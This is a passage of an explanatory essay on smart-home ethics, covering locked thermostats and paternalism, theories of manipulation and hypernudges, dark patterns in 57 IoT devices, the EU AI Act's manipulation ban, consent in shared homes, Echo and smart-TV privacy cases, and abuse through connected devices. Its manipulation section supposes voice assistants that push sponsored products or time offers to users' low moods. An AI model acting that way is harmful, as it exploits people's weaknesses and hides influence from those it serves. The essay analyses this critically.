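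Calling the lock paternalism therefore misses the strongest arguments for and against it. The argument for it is that people override most often when the grid is under the most strain. In Ontario they did so on 6% of days above 80°F (27°C) and 2.8% of days below 70°F (21°C), and an override cancelled the feature's effect on the setpoint. A company that has to prevent a blackout can't rely on savings that customers can cancel in the worst heat.

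But the same figures suggest that a lock may save little electricity. If 6% of Xcel's 22,000 members would otherwise have overridden the cut, the lock stopped about 1,300. Colorado members would probably have overridden more often than that, because the cut lasted for hours on a very hot day. In that case the lock saved more electricity, but only by overruling more people who objected. Some of them may have had a baby or a heart condition, and a lock without exceptions applies to them just as it does to people who are merely annoyed.

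Xcel's reply that the programme was voluntary holds only to the extent that members understood what they had joined. After years of being able to override, many reasonably expected that they always could. A company that wants emergency powers could remind members of them at the start of each summer and let people with a medical need opt out. It could instead ask customers to use less. Xcel issued an emergency alert when heat and a power-plant outage strained the supply in August 2025, and a Colorado General Assembly briefing on demand response cites the alert as an example of this approach.

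*Automating heat pump flexibility*, a report by the innovation agency Nesta, shows how remote control can work with more notice. In a small British pilot between February and April 2023, Nesta and Centre for Net Zero, a research unit founded by the energy company Octopus Energy, controlled the heat pumps of 12 households. Each household first stated the highest and lowest temperatures it would accept. The researchers set the thermostat to the highest temperature for two or three hours to store some warmth, then to the lowest for another two or three hours. They did this 20 times, each time giving 24 hours' notice.

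Households opted out of these events 26 times beforehand and 11 times while they were under way. The researchers had asked people to opt out if they would be away, so some of the 26 were not objections. Most who opted out during an event did so because they were too cold. Nine of the ten people who answered the final survey found the remote control acceptable, and the tenth found it slightly acceptable. Morning events were less popular, partly because the heat pump woke some people at five.

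The volunteers were unusually interested in energy, and some had elaborate systems of their own, so their approval is weak evidence about other households. The researchers also surveyed only one person in each home. The participants thought that the others had felt much the same, but they may have been mistaken. The estimated 18% drop in electricity use while the heating was turned down was not statistically significant. The pilot does show that a scheme can let people refuse at any moment without most of them doing so, at least when they are keen to help.

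### Three tests

To judge a device or company that acts against somebody's wish, it helps to ask whose good it serves, what notice people get, and how easily they can refuse.

| | Whose good | What notice | How easy to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario price feature | The household's bill and the grid | Screens at sign-up | Turn the thermostat down, or move the slider to 1 |
| Colorado lock | The grid | A message on the locked thermostat | Impossible for hours |
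| British heat-pump pilot | The grid | 24 hours | Opt out beforehand, or change the thermostat |

When an action serves only the person it overrules, and that person is a competent adult, they should be able to refuse by pressing a button. When it protects other people from serious harm, there is a case for making refusal harder, but the household should then get better notice, because people need time to find a fan or go to a friend's house. Neither justification applies to an action that mainly serves the company. These distinctions are harder to apply when it is unclear whether the person understands the risk.

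### The cooker that turns itself off

Suppose Ana's mother has twice left a pan on the heat and gone to bed. Ana wants to fit a device that cuts the power to the cooker when nobody has moved in the kitchen for 20 minutes. Her mother, who makes stock that simmers all afternoon, doesn't want the device.

Dworkin distinguishes several positions that would lead to different advice for Ana. A soft paternalist allows interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In Mill's example, one may stop a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge to warn him. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep him off the bridge even if he knew it was damaged. A weak paternalist would correct the means people choose when those means defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist would also overrule the ends.

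If Ana's mother wants to cook safely but forgets the pan, the shut-off helps her do what she wants, and a weak paternalist would approve. If she says she knows she might forget and would rather take the chance than have a machine supervise her, she understands the facts but values her independence more than her safety. Only a strong paternalist would install the shut-off anyway.

If she lives in a cottage with no neighbours, the risk is mostly hers. But in a block of flats, a fire could kill the family upstairs, and a landlord could require the device for the same reason as a smoke alarm. The shut-off then partly protects other people, so she has less right to refuse it.

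The design can reduce the conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the device would cut the power 100 times a year, and that 99 of those times she is in the next room and knows the pan is on. A device that cuts the power at once spoils the stock 99 times to prevent one possible fire. One that beeps and waits a minute for her to press a button might spoil it only four times, if she hears the beep the other 95. In the dangerous case she is asleep and doesn't answer, so the power goes off. As in the soft paternalist's bridge example, the beep alerts her to the pan and leaves the decision to her. The button should be on the cooker, because she could press one on her phone out of habit without looking at the pan.

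Beeping doesn't solve the problem if she has dementia, because she may press the button without understanding why the device beeped. The device can detect that somebody answered but not whether she understood the danger, and her understanding may vary from day to day. A doctor or somebody who knows her well has to judge whether she understands, and judge again as her condition changes.

Ana might also argue that the shut-off protects her mother's autonomy in the long run, because it could let her stay at home instead of moving into care. Dworkin describes this kind of argument for restricting a person's choices now to preserve their ability to choose later. It is a strong argument if a move is likely and the device would delay it. Without evidence for both, it could excuse almost any restriction on an old person. Kantians would reject it for a competent adult even with that evidence, because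 they think overruling her treats her as a means to her own good.

Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it also interferes with people it isn't protecting. *Technology Paternalism* (2024), from the BigBrotherAwards, a German negative prize for threats to privacy and freedom, criticises a train-door alarm so harsh that it startles passengers who aren't getting on or off. The shut-off would likewise interrupt Ana whenever she cooks at her mother's, a minor drawback that a household should still take into account.

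Monitoring is harder to classify, because a motion sensor that alerts Ana when her mother gets up doesn't stop her mother doing anything. Her mother may still change her behaviour, for example by staying out of the kitchen at night so that Ana won't ring to ask what is wrong. If Ana installs the sensor secretly, her mother can't object, and under Dworkin's second condition she hasn't consented, because she doesn't know about it.

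If Ana's mother is steady on her feet and the sensor mainly stops Ana worrying, Ana can't justify it as being for her mother's own good. She could instead ask for it as a favour, which her mother might well grant. They could also set the sensor to alert her mother first and contact Ana only if her mother hasn't answered within half an hour.

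## Manipulation: when a helpful home steers its occupants

If Ana openly asks her mother to accept a motion sensor, her mother can refuse. If Ana falsely says that the insurance company requires one, her mother still makes the decision, but Ana has steered it. The locked thermostats in Colorado took a choice away from people, whereas manipulation leaves them the choice but interferes with how they make it. This makes manipulation easy to miss in a smart home, where devices constantly make suggestions.

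### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion and coercion are open. Ana persuades her mother if she gives her reasons or incentives to consider, such as a reminder of her last fall or an offer to pay for the sensor. She coerces her mother if she leaves her no acceptable alternative, for example by threatening to stop paying her mother's rent. Unlike people who have been coerced, people who have been manipulated don't fully understand what influenced their decision.

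Manipulators can hide their influence by lying, but they can also use the truth. Ana could ring at bedtime, when her mother is most anxious, and mention in passing that a neighbour has broken a hip. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulators exploit weaknesses such as anxiety, guilt or the tendency to give vivid events too much weight. The better they know a particular person's weaknesses, the more effective they are. But Susser and colleagues consider only hiddenness strictly necessary for manipulation.

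Susser and colleagues test the definition of manipulation on a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, his friends parade martinis in front of him until he has one. This is not manipulation, they say, because he can see what his friends are doing. In the other version, friends who know he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, although he agrees he shouldn't drink. By the same reasoning, a smart home could manipulate people into saving energy.

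The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hidden influence is hard to define, since few people know the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only be able to rely on reasonable assumptions, such as that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to print the warnings to make smokers drink instead, the influence would be hidden. Ben doesn't need to know how his thermostat's software works, but he assumes that its maker wrote the energy-saving tips to save him energy.

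Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. A nutrition label is not hidden and exploits no weakness. Minnesota's case is less clear. To get more people to pay their taxes, the state told them that 90% of Minnesotans already did. This was true, but the state may have hidden its purpose.

### Careless influence

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that people can manipulate others openly. In one of his examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a woman cancels a trip to New York because her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, an obvious attempt to make her feel guilty. In another, Zaire, a marketing expert who had no plans to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why they appear, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

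Susser and colleagues would say that the woman who cancelled her trip saw the pressure and gave in to a bad reason. They could also say that Zaire knows why she sees the advertisements but not how much they are changing her mind, so part of the influence is still hidden. The guilt trip is a harder case for them, because most people would call it manipulative.

Klenk instead sees manipulation as careless influence. On this view, people manipulate someone if they try to get them to do, think or feel something by a method they chose without caring whether it reveals any reasons to do so. This holds even if they are certain that good reasons exist. For example, a parent who gets a small child into a coat by turning it into a game knows that it is cold outside but doesn't use the game to explain that. Klenk counts such cases as manipulation but suspects that they are often permissible.

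Critics can object that this definition makes most selling manipulative. Klenk accepts that many sales would count but replies that calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The definition therefore covers a very large number of actions, and identifying the harmful ones requires another theory.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, victims can prevent it by noticing it. Governments might then try to educate the public instead of restraining sellers. Susser and colleagues largely avoid this problem by judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, even if they don't always succeed.

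The two definitions require different evidence. To apply the first, a researcher could tell people how a suggestion reached them and see whether they are surprised. To apply the second, the researcher needs to know why the designers chose the suggestion. Klenk suggests asking whether the makers of a meditation app would have chosen their notifications even if these gave users no reason to meditate. If the answer is yes, the notifications are manipulative by his definition, although the paper has "no" at that point, apparently by mistake.

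### Nudges that adapt

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that data make nudges much more powerful. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows an ambulance as much as a car. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new one from the car's position and the traffic. Yeung calls such a continuously updated, personalised nudge a hypernudge.

Hypernudges adjust the choices offered to a person in response to what that person does and to trends across the whole population. They also send data back to the designer, who can reuse it for other purposes. A sticker on Ben's thermostat saying that 18°C saves money is an ordinary nudge. A hypernudging app could try the message at different hours, learn that he agrees most often just after the gas bill arrives, and use wording that worked in thousands of other homes. One company can also reach millions of homes at once,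 which Yeung considers a reason for greater concern.

*Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, so personalisation alone doesn't make one. Mills describes a programme that texted American students different messages depending on whether they had not begun, partly completed or finished a financial aid application. It needed only a short computer script, and the messages changed only at fixed intervals. Under this definition, the older Nest's learned schedule isn't obviously a hypernudge, since it adapts the heating to people more than it steers them. The app that learns when Ben is likely to agree is a clearer case.

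Yeung's example of Google Maps shows that hypernudges don't have to be hidden, although Susser and colleagues describe them that way. The app openly guides drivers to a destination they chose, but few drivers know how it picks the route. Whether a hypernudge manipulates people therefore depends on what it steers them towards and what they understand about it.

### Dark patterns in 57 devices

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Kowalcyzk, Gunawan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices*, looked for dark patterns in 57 devices of nine types, including speakers, cameras, televisions, light bulbs and a fridge. They bought the devices in the United States between 2017 and 2022 and kept all of them except two televisions in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat.

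For the main tests, from October 2021 to June 2022, the researchers reset each device, put it on a separate network and gave it a new account if it needed one. They then followed a script in which they set up the device, tried as many features and settings as they could, and tried to leave by logging out, removing the device or deleting its data. During account setup, they chose the option the screen favoured, or the first one offered if it favoured none.

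The researchers recorded about 20 hours of video, and one of them marked every dark pattern in it. Her list combined patterns from earlier studies of websites and apps with 12 new ones from a pilot test. One new pattern was the opt-out that doesn't last, where people can answer "yes" or "not now" but never "no". A second researcher independently marked the patterns for one device of each type. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.56 on whether a pattern was present and 0.42 on how often it appeared, so the counts are approximate.

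The researchers found 1,255 instances of 52 patterns. Each device had between 3 and 90 instances, with a median of 15. Devices had nine different patterns on average according to the results section, but 10 to 11 according to the introduction. The most common pattern was making one option look more prominent than another. It occurred about six times per device, so it made up over a quarter of all instances. More than 60% of the devices had opt-outs that didn't last, and about 60% offered no way to delete the account.

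Speakers, doorbells and cameras had the highest totals of dark patterns, with a median of 38 for speakers. Kowalczyk and colleagues suggest that devices with more features offer more places for dark patterns. People use speakers by voice, through an app and sometimes on a screen, so the researchers spent longer exploring them. Across all devices, longer recordings tended to contain more dark patterns (a correlation of 0.59).

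The manufacturer also seems to matter. The median total was 58 for Amazon's devices and 33 for Google's. All seven speakers came from Amazon, Google or Apple, and three of the four doorbells came from Amazon or Google, so the study can't fully separate the effect of device type from that of the maker. Some devices of the same type differed widely, as these examples from the two ends of the range show.

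| Type | High total | Low total |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Google Nest Mini: 69 in 45 minutes of video | Apple HomePod Mini: 5 in 31 minutes |
| Camera | Amazon's Ring indoor camera: 55 in 16 minutes | Amcrest camera: 5 in 12 minutes |
| Streaming device | Amazon Fire TV: 79 in 52 minutes | Roku TV: 7 in 25 minutes |

A speaker or camera can evidently do its job with few dark patterns. Testing time doesn't explain the gaps either, since the Fire TV video was twice as long as the Roku one but had 11 times as many instances. The test procedure may have inflated some totals. When several devices shared an app, the researchers explored it fully only once, so they may have counted most of the app's dark patterns under one device. This could help explain why one Ring doorbell had the highest total, while another was not among the ten highest.

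Kowalcyzk and colleagues consider their figures a minimum, because a single session misses patterns that appear after weeks of use. But they deliberately explored more screens than most people would. They also gave every pattern equal weight, so a brightly coloured button counts as much as an account that users cannot delete.

Not all of the 1,255 instances are manipulation. A device that requires an account does so openly, and people may resent it without being misled. In Samsung's SmartThings app, by contrast, a tile that looked like a built-in feature started a download when the researchers pressed it. The researchers also suspect that many prominent buttons and preselected boxes come from design templates. If nobody at the company meant to influence users, neither definition of manipulation applies, although the designs steer people in the same way.

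### Advertisements in the home

Some of these patterns were advertisements. On the Fire TV, the researchers, using an account without Prime, couldn't scroll through the films without passing rows that promoted Prime. Other rows were labelled "sponsored", and the researchers couldn't tell who had sponsored them or how.

Advertising has since spread to other devices. In September 2025, Samsung confirmed that it was testing advertisements on the screens of some Family Hub refrigerators that people in the United States had already bought. These advertisements are easy to recognise, so they are more of an annoyance than a hidden influence. But buyers might reasonably have assumed that the screen was for their own use.

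Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that he saw opportunities for advertising in conversations with the company's voice assistant, Alexa+. Yeung points out that search engine users could in theory look through hundreds of thousands of results, but usually visit only those on the first page or two. A speaker may read out only one suggestion, so a company that pays for that place gains more than it would from a place in search results, and the listener can't see what the assistant left out.

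### Does personalisation make manipulation likelier?

The argument that a smart home manipulates its occupants has three parts. A device that learns their habits can find out when they are receptive to suggestions. The company behind the device gains if they accept those suggestions. And occupants can't see why a suggestion came when it did, so they can't allow for its influence.

Susser and colleagues' best example of the first part comes from outside the home. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that it offered advertisers a way to target people by their emotions. Many home devices can't tell who is in the room, let alone how that person feels. And even a considerate assistant needs to know when people are receptive, to avoid interrupting them at a bad time.

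A seller can gain from predicting a person's mood even when many of the predictions are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana feels low one evening in five and buys what a service suggests on 4% of those evenings, compared with 2% of others. If the service makes its suggestions on random evenings, she buys on 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4% of them. If it makes them only on evenings when it predicts a low mood, and is right half the time, she buys on 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3%, which is a quarter more sales from the same number of suggestions.

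The software only has to learn which evenings produce the most sales, so it doesn't need to represent sadness either. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues, who hold that an influence is manipulative only if somebody means to hide it, because the company may never have discovered that it was selling to a sad person. Klenk's definition fits better, because a company that chooses its methods purely by sales doesn't care whether they show Ana a reason to buy.

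The second part is true of nearly all trade, and the buyer usually gains as well. Companies also want repeat customers, which discourages them from selling things people will regret buying. This incentive is weaker when buyers blame themselves for a bad purchase and never learn how the suggestion reached them.

The third part depends on design. A company can label paid suggestions, and an assistant could explain its suggestions when asked. People also know that sellers want to sell. But a label such as "sponsored" shows only that somebody paid, not why the suggestion came on a Sunday night. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing familiar technology, much as they look through their glasses and not at them. This seems true of a speaker that has been in the kitchen for three years.

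Companies therefore have the means and often the motive to manipulate people at home, but we can't infer from this how often they do it. A company could test for manipulation by randomly varying when it makes suggestions. If people bought more at certain hours but were more likely to regret those purchases a week later, the timing would probably be exploiting a weakness. If they were just as pleased with them as with purchases made at other hours, the timing might simply be convenient.

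### Three suggestions to Ana

Suppose the family's assistant tells Ana that a different electricity tariff would have saved £90 over the past year, and shows her the calculation. This looks like ordinary persuasion, because she can check the figures and decide. But if the company earns a commission and compares only the suppliers that pay it, she will wrongly assume it has searched the whole market. Under the first definition, the influence is hidden, even though the £90 saving is real and she is better off.

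Under Klenk's definition, whether the company manipulated Ana depends on why it showed her the calculation. It didn't manipulate her if it was trying to help her see whether switching made sense, but it did if it would just as happily have used a countdown clock had that sold more tariffs. Ana would see the same screen in both cases, so Klenk's test is hard for an outsider to apply.

Next, Ana asks the assistant to add coffee to the shopping list, and it suggests a brand whose maker has paid for the mention. If the assistant doesn't disclose this, she may take the suggestion as neutral or based on her past purchases, so the influence is hidden. If it does disclose the sponsorship, Susser and colleagues would probably not object, but Klenk might, because naming a brand gives Ana no reason to prefer it.

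Ana may lose very little, perhaps 50p on a coffee she enjoys. But in a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people's autonomy more deeply than their finances. Their argument is more convincing for decisions that matter to a person. Ana probably wouldn't mind much if she learned about the coffee, but she would if the assistant had steered her choice of doctor in the same way.

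Finally, a film service offers Ana a comedy on Sunday evenings, when she usually feels low. If she asked it to cheer her up on Sundays, the timing serves her own aim and nothing is hidden. If the service has learned that she will rent almost anything on a Sunday, and offers her its most expensive films then, the timing is hidden and targeted, and it exploits a weakness. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction about Uber's notifications urging drivers to keep working. They don't think these are manipulative, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver had bills due.

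Suppose Ana's brother, who knows that she finds Sundays hard, suggests the same comedy without saying why. Both definitions may count him as a manipulator, because he is hiding his reason and suggesting a film doesn't reveal it, but most people would call him tactful. Unlike the film service, he is trying to do what Ana would want, a difference that neither definition takes into account. A practical test for a home should therefore also consider whose aims the suggestion serves, and whether the person would still welcome it after learning how it was made.

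Even that test may give the wrong answer if the service has changed what Ana wants. After a year of Sunday films, she might welcome every suggestion, just as the family came to like 23°C after the thermostat gradually raised the temperature.

### What European law bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same condition about harm, covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic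 situation.

The law is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition in one way and narrower in others. It applies if distorting people's behaviour is the aim or the effect, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody intended the distortion. But Susser and colleagues think people can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway, and the law doesn't cover that. It also wouldn't cover Ana's coffee, because the harm is too small. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish banned manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

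Ana's Sunday films would probably be legal under Article 5 too, since feeling low once a week isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities and a few unnecessary rentals would hardly be significant harm. The ban is more relevant to her mother. If an assistant learned that she agreed to things when she was confused, and repeatedly sold her unnecessary insurance, it would be exploiting her age or disability and could do serious financial harm.

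The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to cover more ordinary cases, including dark patterns and personalised offers that exploit weaknesses. The Commission consulted the public on it between July and October 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year. EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive selling, and EU data-protection law limits how companies may use the records that make such targeting possible.

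## Consent: who agreed to what in a shared home

Companies that keep records of a household usually rely on an agreement that somebody there accepted. In Ana and Ben's home, Ben accepted the thermostat's agreement when he installed it, because the app wouldn't continue until he did. Ana and their son never saw the agreement, and Ana's mother doesn't know that the thermostat records anything.

### Four conditions

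The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. In a home, this means four conditions: people must know what they are agreeing to, agree to a particular purpose rather than whatever the company thinks of later, be able to refuse without pressure, and be able to change their minds. When Ana lets a plumber in, her consent meets all four without any paperwork, but habit learning makes each one harder to meet.

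People often don't know that a device is recording them. Hubert, Carugati and colleagues point out in *Take it Personally* (2020) that people switch on a smart light like an ordinary one, without realising that this leaves a record. Even people who know what a device records can't list everything a company could infer from it. Greveler, Justus and Loehr showed in 2012 that an electricity meter reporting every two seconds could reveal which film a television was playing, because bright scenes use more power than dark ones. People who agree to a meter for accurate bills can't be expected to foresee that.

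Software updates make it hard to keep consent specific. Ben may have bought a speaker to set timers, and a few years later it may run an assistant that remembers what the family eats. If he agreed to "improving our services", the company can argue that his agreement covers almost any new feature. Consent may not be voluntary if refusing stops the speaker from working, especially after he has paid for it and mounted it on the wall.

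Revoking consent is difficult because a learned model can remain after the data behind it is deleted. In the Bayesian example, a week of Ana's mother setting 23°C raised the thermostat's estimate from 20°C to 21.9°C. If Ben then deletes the log of her settings, the estimate stays at 21.9°C, because the thermostat stores it separately. The software could remove her influence exactly by subtracting her seven settings from the sums in the formula, which would return the estimate to 20°C. It has to do this before deleting the log, because the subtraction requires the logged settings. A large neural network can't be corrected this simply, because each example slightly changes a great many numbers.

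### The Echo setting that Amazon withdrew

Until March 2025, some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let the speaker interpret their commands itself. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reported that Amazon had emailed these customers to say the setting would end on 28 March. According to The Washington Times (2025), Amazon would move them to "Don't save recordings", under which the audio goes to its servers and Amazon deletes it after handling the request. KIRO 7 quoted Amazon's explanation that its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud.

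SC Media's *Amazon to remove local voice processing for Echo devices* reported that Amazon would disable Voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking, for customers who refused to let the company store recordings. These customers would no longer get personalised answers.

Particle News reported that under 0.03% of customers had used the old "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting. That is weak evidence that the rest didn't care, because the setting was available only on three Echo models in the United States. It also protected people less than its name suggested. *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* explains that Alexa still sent audio to the cloud for calls, messages and the samples it used to learn a person's voice.

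Amazon can fairly say that a small speaker can't run a large language model, and that it deletes customers' audio on request. The first point explains why Alexa+, the new assistant Amazon was preparing for, still runs in the cloud. A kitchen timer doesn't need the cloud, since the speakers had been handling simple commands without it. Customers had bought a speaker that let them keep their audio out of the cloud, and they got two weeks' notice to accept the new terms or stop talking to it. They can still keep all audio from Amazon by pressing the button that turns off the microphones, but the speaker then can't hear any commands.

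### Children's voices

In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking the law on children's online privacy. The law requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from a child under 13, to delete the data if the parent asks, and to keep it no longer than they reasonably need it. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and sometimes kept the transcripts even then. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'.

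Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million to settle the FTC's Alexa case. The settlement, which a federal court approved in July 2023, also barred Amazon from creating or improving products with voice recordings that parents had asked it to delete. The same day it announced that case, the FTC announced another against Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, whose staff had watched customers' private videos. Ring had to delete the data, models and algorithms it had derived from videos it reviewed unlawfully. That remedy addresses what models have already learned from private recordings, but a family could not check for itself whether a company had complied.

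### Televisions that report what is on the screen

Many smart televisions use automatic content recognition (ACR) to identify what people are watching. The television sends short samples of the picture or sound, or digital fingerprints made from them, to a company that matches them against a library of known programmes. Manufacturers use the results for recommendations, audience measurement and advertising.

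The first big case concerned Vizio. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the FTC alleged that from February 2014 Vizio had installed software on about 11 million televisions. By default it recorded second by second what was on the screen, including cable and DVDs, and Vizio shared the information with other companies. Vizio called the setting "Smart Interactivity" and described it as a feature that "enables program offers and suggestions", which did not tell owners that Vizio was recording and sharing what their household watched.

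Vizio settled in February 2017 for $2.2 million. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the settlement required Vizio to ask for express consent separately from its privacy policy, delete viewing data collected before March 2016, and have an independent assessor check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Vizio later agreed to pay another $17 million to settle a customer lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law.

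Nearly nine years later, on 15 December 2025, Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over the same technology. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025) reported the state's claim that the companies had violated the privacy of nearly 20 million people in Texan households. Most of them can't have been the person who set up the TV. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, the state also alleged that reaching Samsung's disclosure could take up to 200 clicks.

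Early rulings were mixed. A court temporarily barred Hisense from collecting Texans' viewing data (Bloomberg Law, *Chinese Smart TV Firm Blocked From Tracking Users in Texas Case*, 2025). A similar order against Samsung lasted one day (Android Authority, 2026). Texas withdrew its claims against LG after a judge refused such an order, but evidently revived them, because LG settled in May 2026.

Samsung had settled in February. Neither it nor LG paid a fine, and both agreed to get Texans' consent before collecting viewing data. LG must show a pop-up explanation and offer a simple way to opt out, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026). Sony, Hisense and TCL had not settled by the end of July 2026. Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the suits, is about to leave office. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff,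 Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that his successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, so the three remaining cases may not continue as they began. In California, a federal judge has dismissed most of a proposed class action against Sony over viewing data but let two claims continue, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*.

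These settlements improve the question that people are asked, but they help only if the television acts on the answer. In *Watching the Watchers*, researchers at Northeastern University tested whether it does. They played the same content on 12 televisions, whose operating systems run about 95% of smart televisions in the United States, in ten situations such as watching an antenna broadcast or using a games console. They tested every situation with ACR on and again after opting out, running 5,943 automated experiments in total. They identified the servers involved by looking for those whose traffic responded to what was on the screen.

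Most of the televisions stopped sending data to these servers after the opt-out, but Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets did not stop completely, and on the Vizio set opting out made no difference (anoni.net, 2026, *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*). The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it was viewing data. Vizio says it was only routine diagnostic and performance data. That is possible, since one server can do several jobs, but the researchers had picked these servers because they reacted to the picture. Samsung says that its televisions stop collecting data at once and that it deletes what it already has. Roku's policy, by contrast, is to keep the data it gathered before the opt-out, and it may still share that data.

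In November 2026, Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge, a technology news site, that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its equivalent in the United States. TCL said that users choose during setup, and Vizio, Sony, Hisense and Panasonic did not answer. Having ACR off by default is an improvement on Vizio's practice in 2014, since most people leave defaults alone. But one person's consent still covers everybody in the room. ACR also samples whatever people plug into the television, so if Ana's mother connects her laptop to show her holiday photographs, the television may sample those too.

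### People who never agreed

Geeng and Roesner (2019) found in *Who's In Control?* that the person who installs the devices in a shared smart home plays an outsized part in choosing, controlling and fixing them. They interviewed 18 people from such homes and also sent them short questions as they went about their days. Parents and children negotiated over how to use the devices. Participants voiced few worries about privacy between the people in the home, but Geeng and Roesner recognise that this may be because most of them had brought in the devices themselves.

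Better controls may not help much if people don't use them. Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that let households limit who could operate each device, for example to people who were at home. Seven households tried it for a month but made little use of the restrictions, largely because their members trusted one another. However, households that volunteer together for a month-long study are probably more harmonious than most.

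Guests and employees have even less say. For *Privacy Perceptions and Designs of Bystanders in Smart Homes*, Yao, Basdeo and colleagues (2019) ran discussion and design sessions with 18 people. How participants felt about somebody else's devices depended partly on their relationship with the owner, and some of their designs needed owner and guest to cooperate. For *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 American childcare workers about their employers' cameras. Whether a nanny minded a camera often depended on how the employer used the recordings, and her ability to set conditions depended on her power in the job. Google advertises an assistant that can answer "When did the nanny come home?", and a nanny who consents to it is making that agreement with the person who pays her wages.

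Tenants can face the same pressure from a landlord. In 2019, tenants of a Manhattan building sued after the landlord installed a lock that opened with a phone app, and the settlement gave them ordinary keys. The keys made their consent voluntary, because a tenant who disliked the app could still get home.

Ana's mother has much less at stake than the nanny or the tenants, and asking her to sign a consent form would be absurd, but her case meets none of the four conditions. She didn't know that the thermostat was learning from her. She wanted to be warm that evening, not to change next week's schedule. She could have refused only by sitting in the cold, and she can't withdraw anything, because her settings are in Ben's account. Ben could fix most of this by telling her when she arrives that the thermostat learns, and by turning off the learning for the week.

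### When the account holder is an abuser

Ben's control of the account is harmless while he means well. He can see on his phone when somebody turned the heating up, change the temperature from his office and work out from the sensors when the house was empty. If he and Ana separate and he moves out, he can still do all of this until somebody removes his access.

Abusers have used smart-home devices to harass and spy on their partners. For *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), the New York Times reporter Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, another's front door code changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. In 2018, a British court jailed a man who had listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted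 tablet that controlled the heating and lights in her home.

These accounts are examples of what can happen, and good figures on how often it does are scarce. This is partly because victim support services have tended to record all abuse through technology as a single category, most of which involves phones and social media. Victims may also not know what is causing the problem. A thermostat that changes by itself looks faulty, and someone who complains about it can seem to be imagining things.

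The usual advice about consent can be dangerous here, because Ben will notice if Ana removes his access, and support workers told Bowles that disconnecting a device can provoke worse violence. A victim may need to plan the change with a specialist first. Companies could help by letting anyone at the thermostat see every remote change made in the past month. This record would show Ana's mother why the house had grown warm, and it would show a victim that a person had caused what looked like a fault.

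### What European law gives an occupant

Suppose the family lives in an EU country. The GDPR protects anybody whose personal data a company handles, whether or not they own the device. It exempts purely personal or household activity, so Ben doesn't break it by looking at the thermostat's history. This exemption doesn't cover the manufacturer, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that it didn't cover a home camera that also filmed the street.

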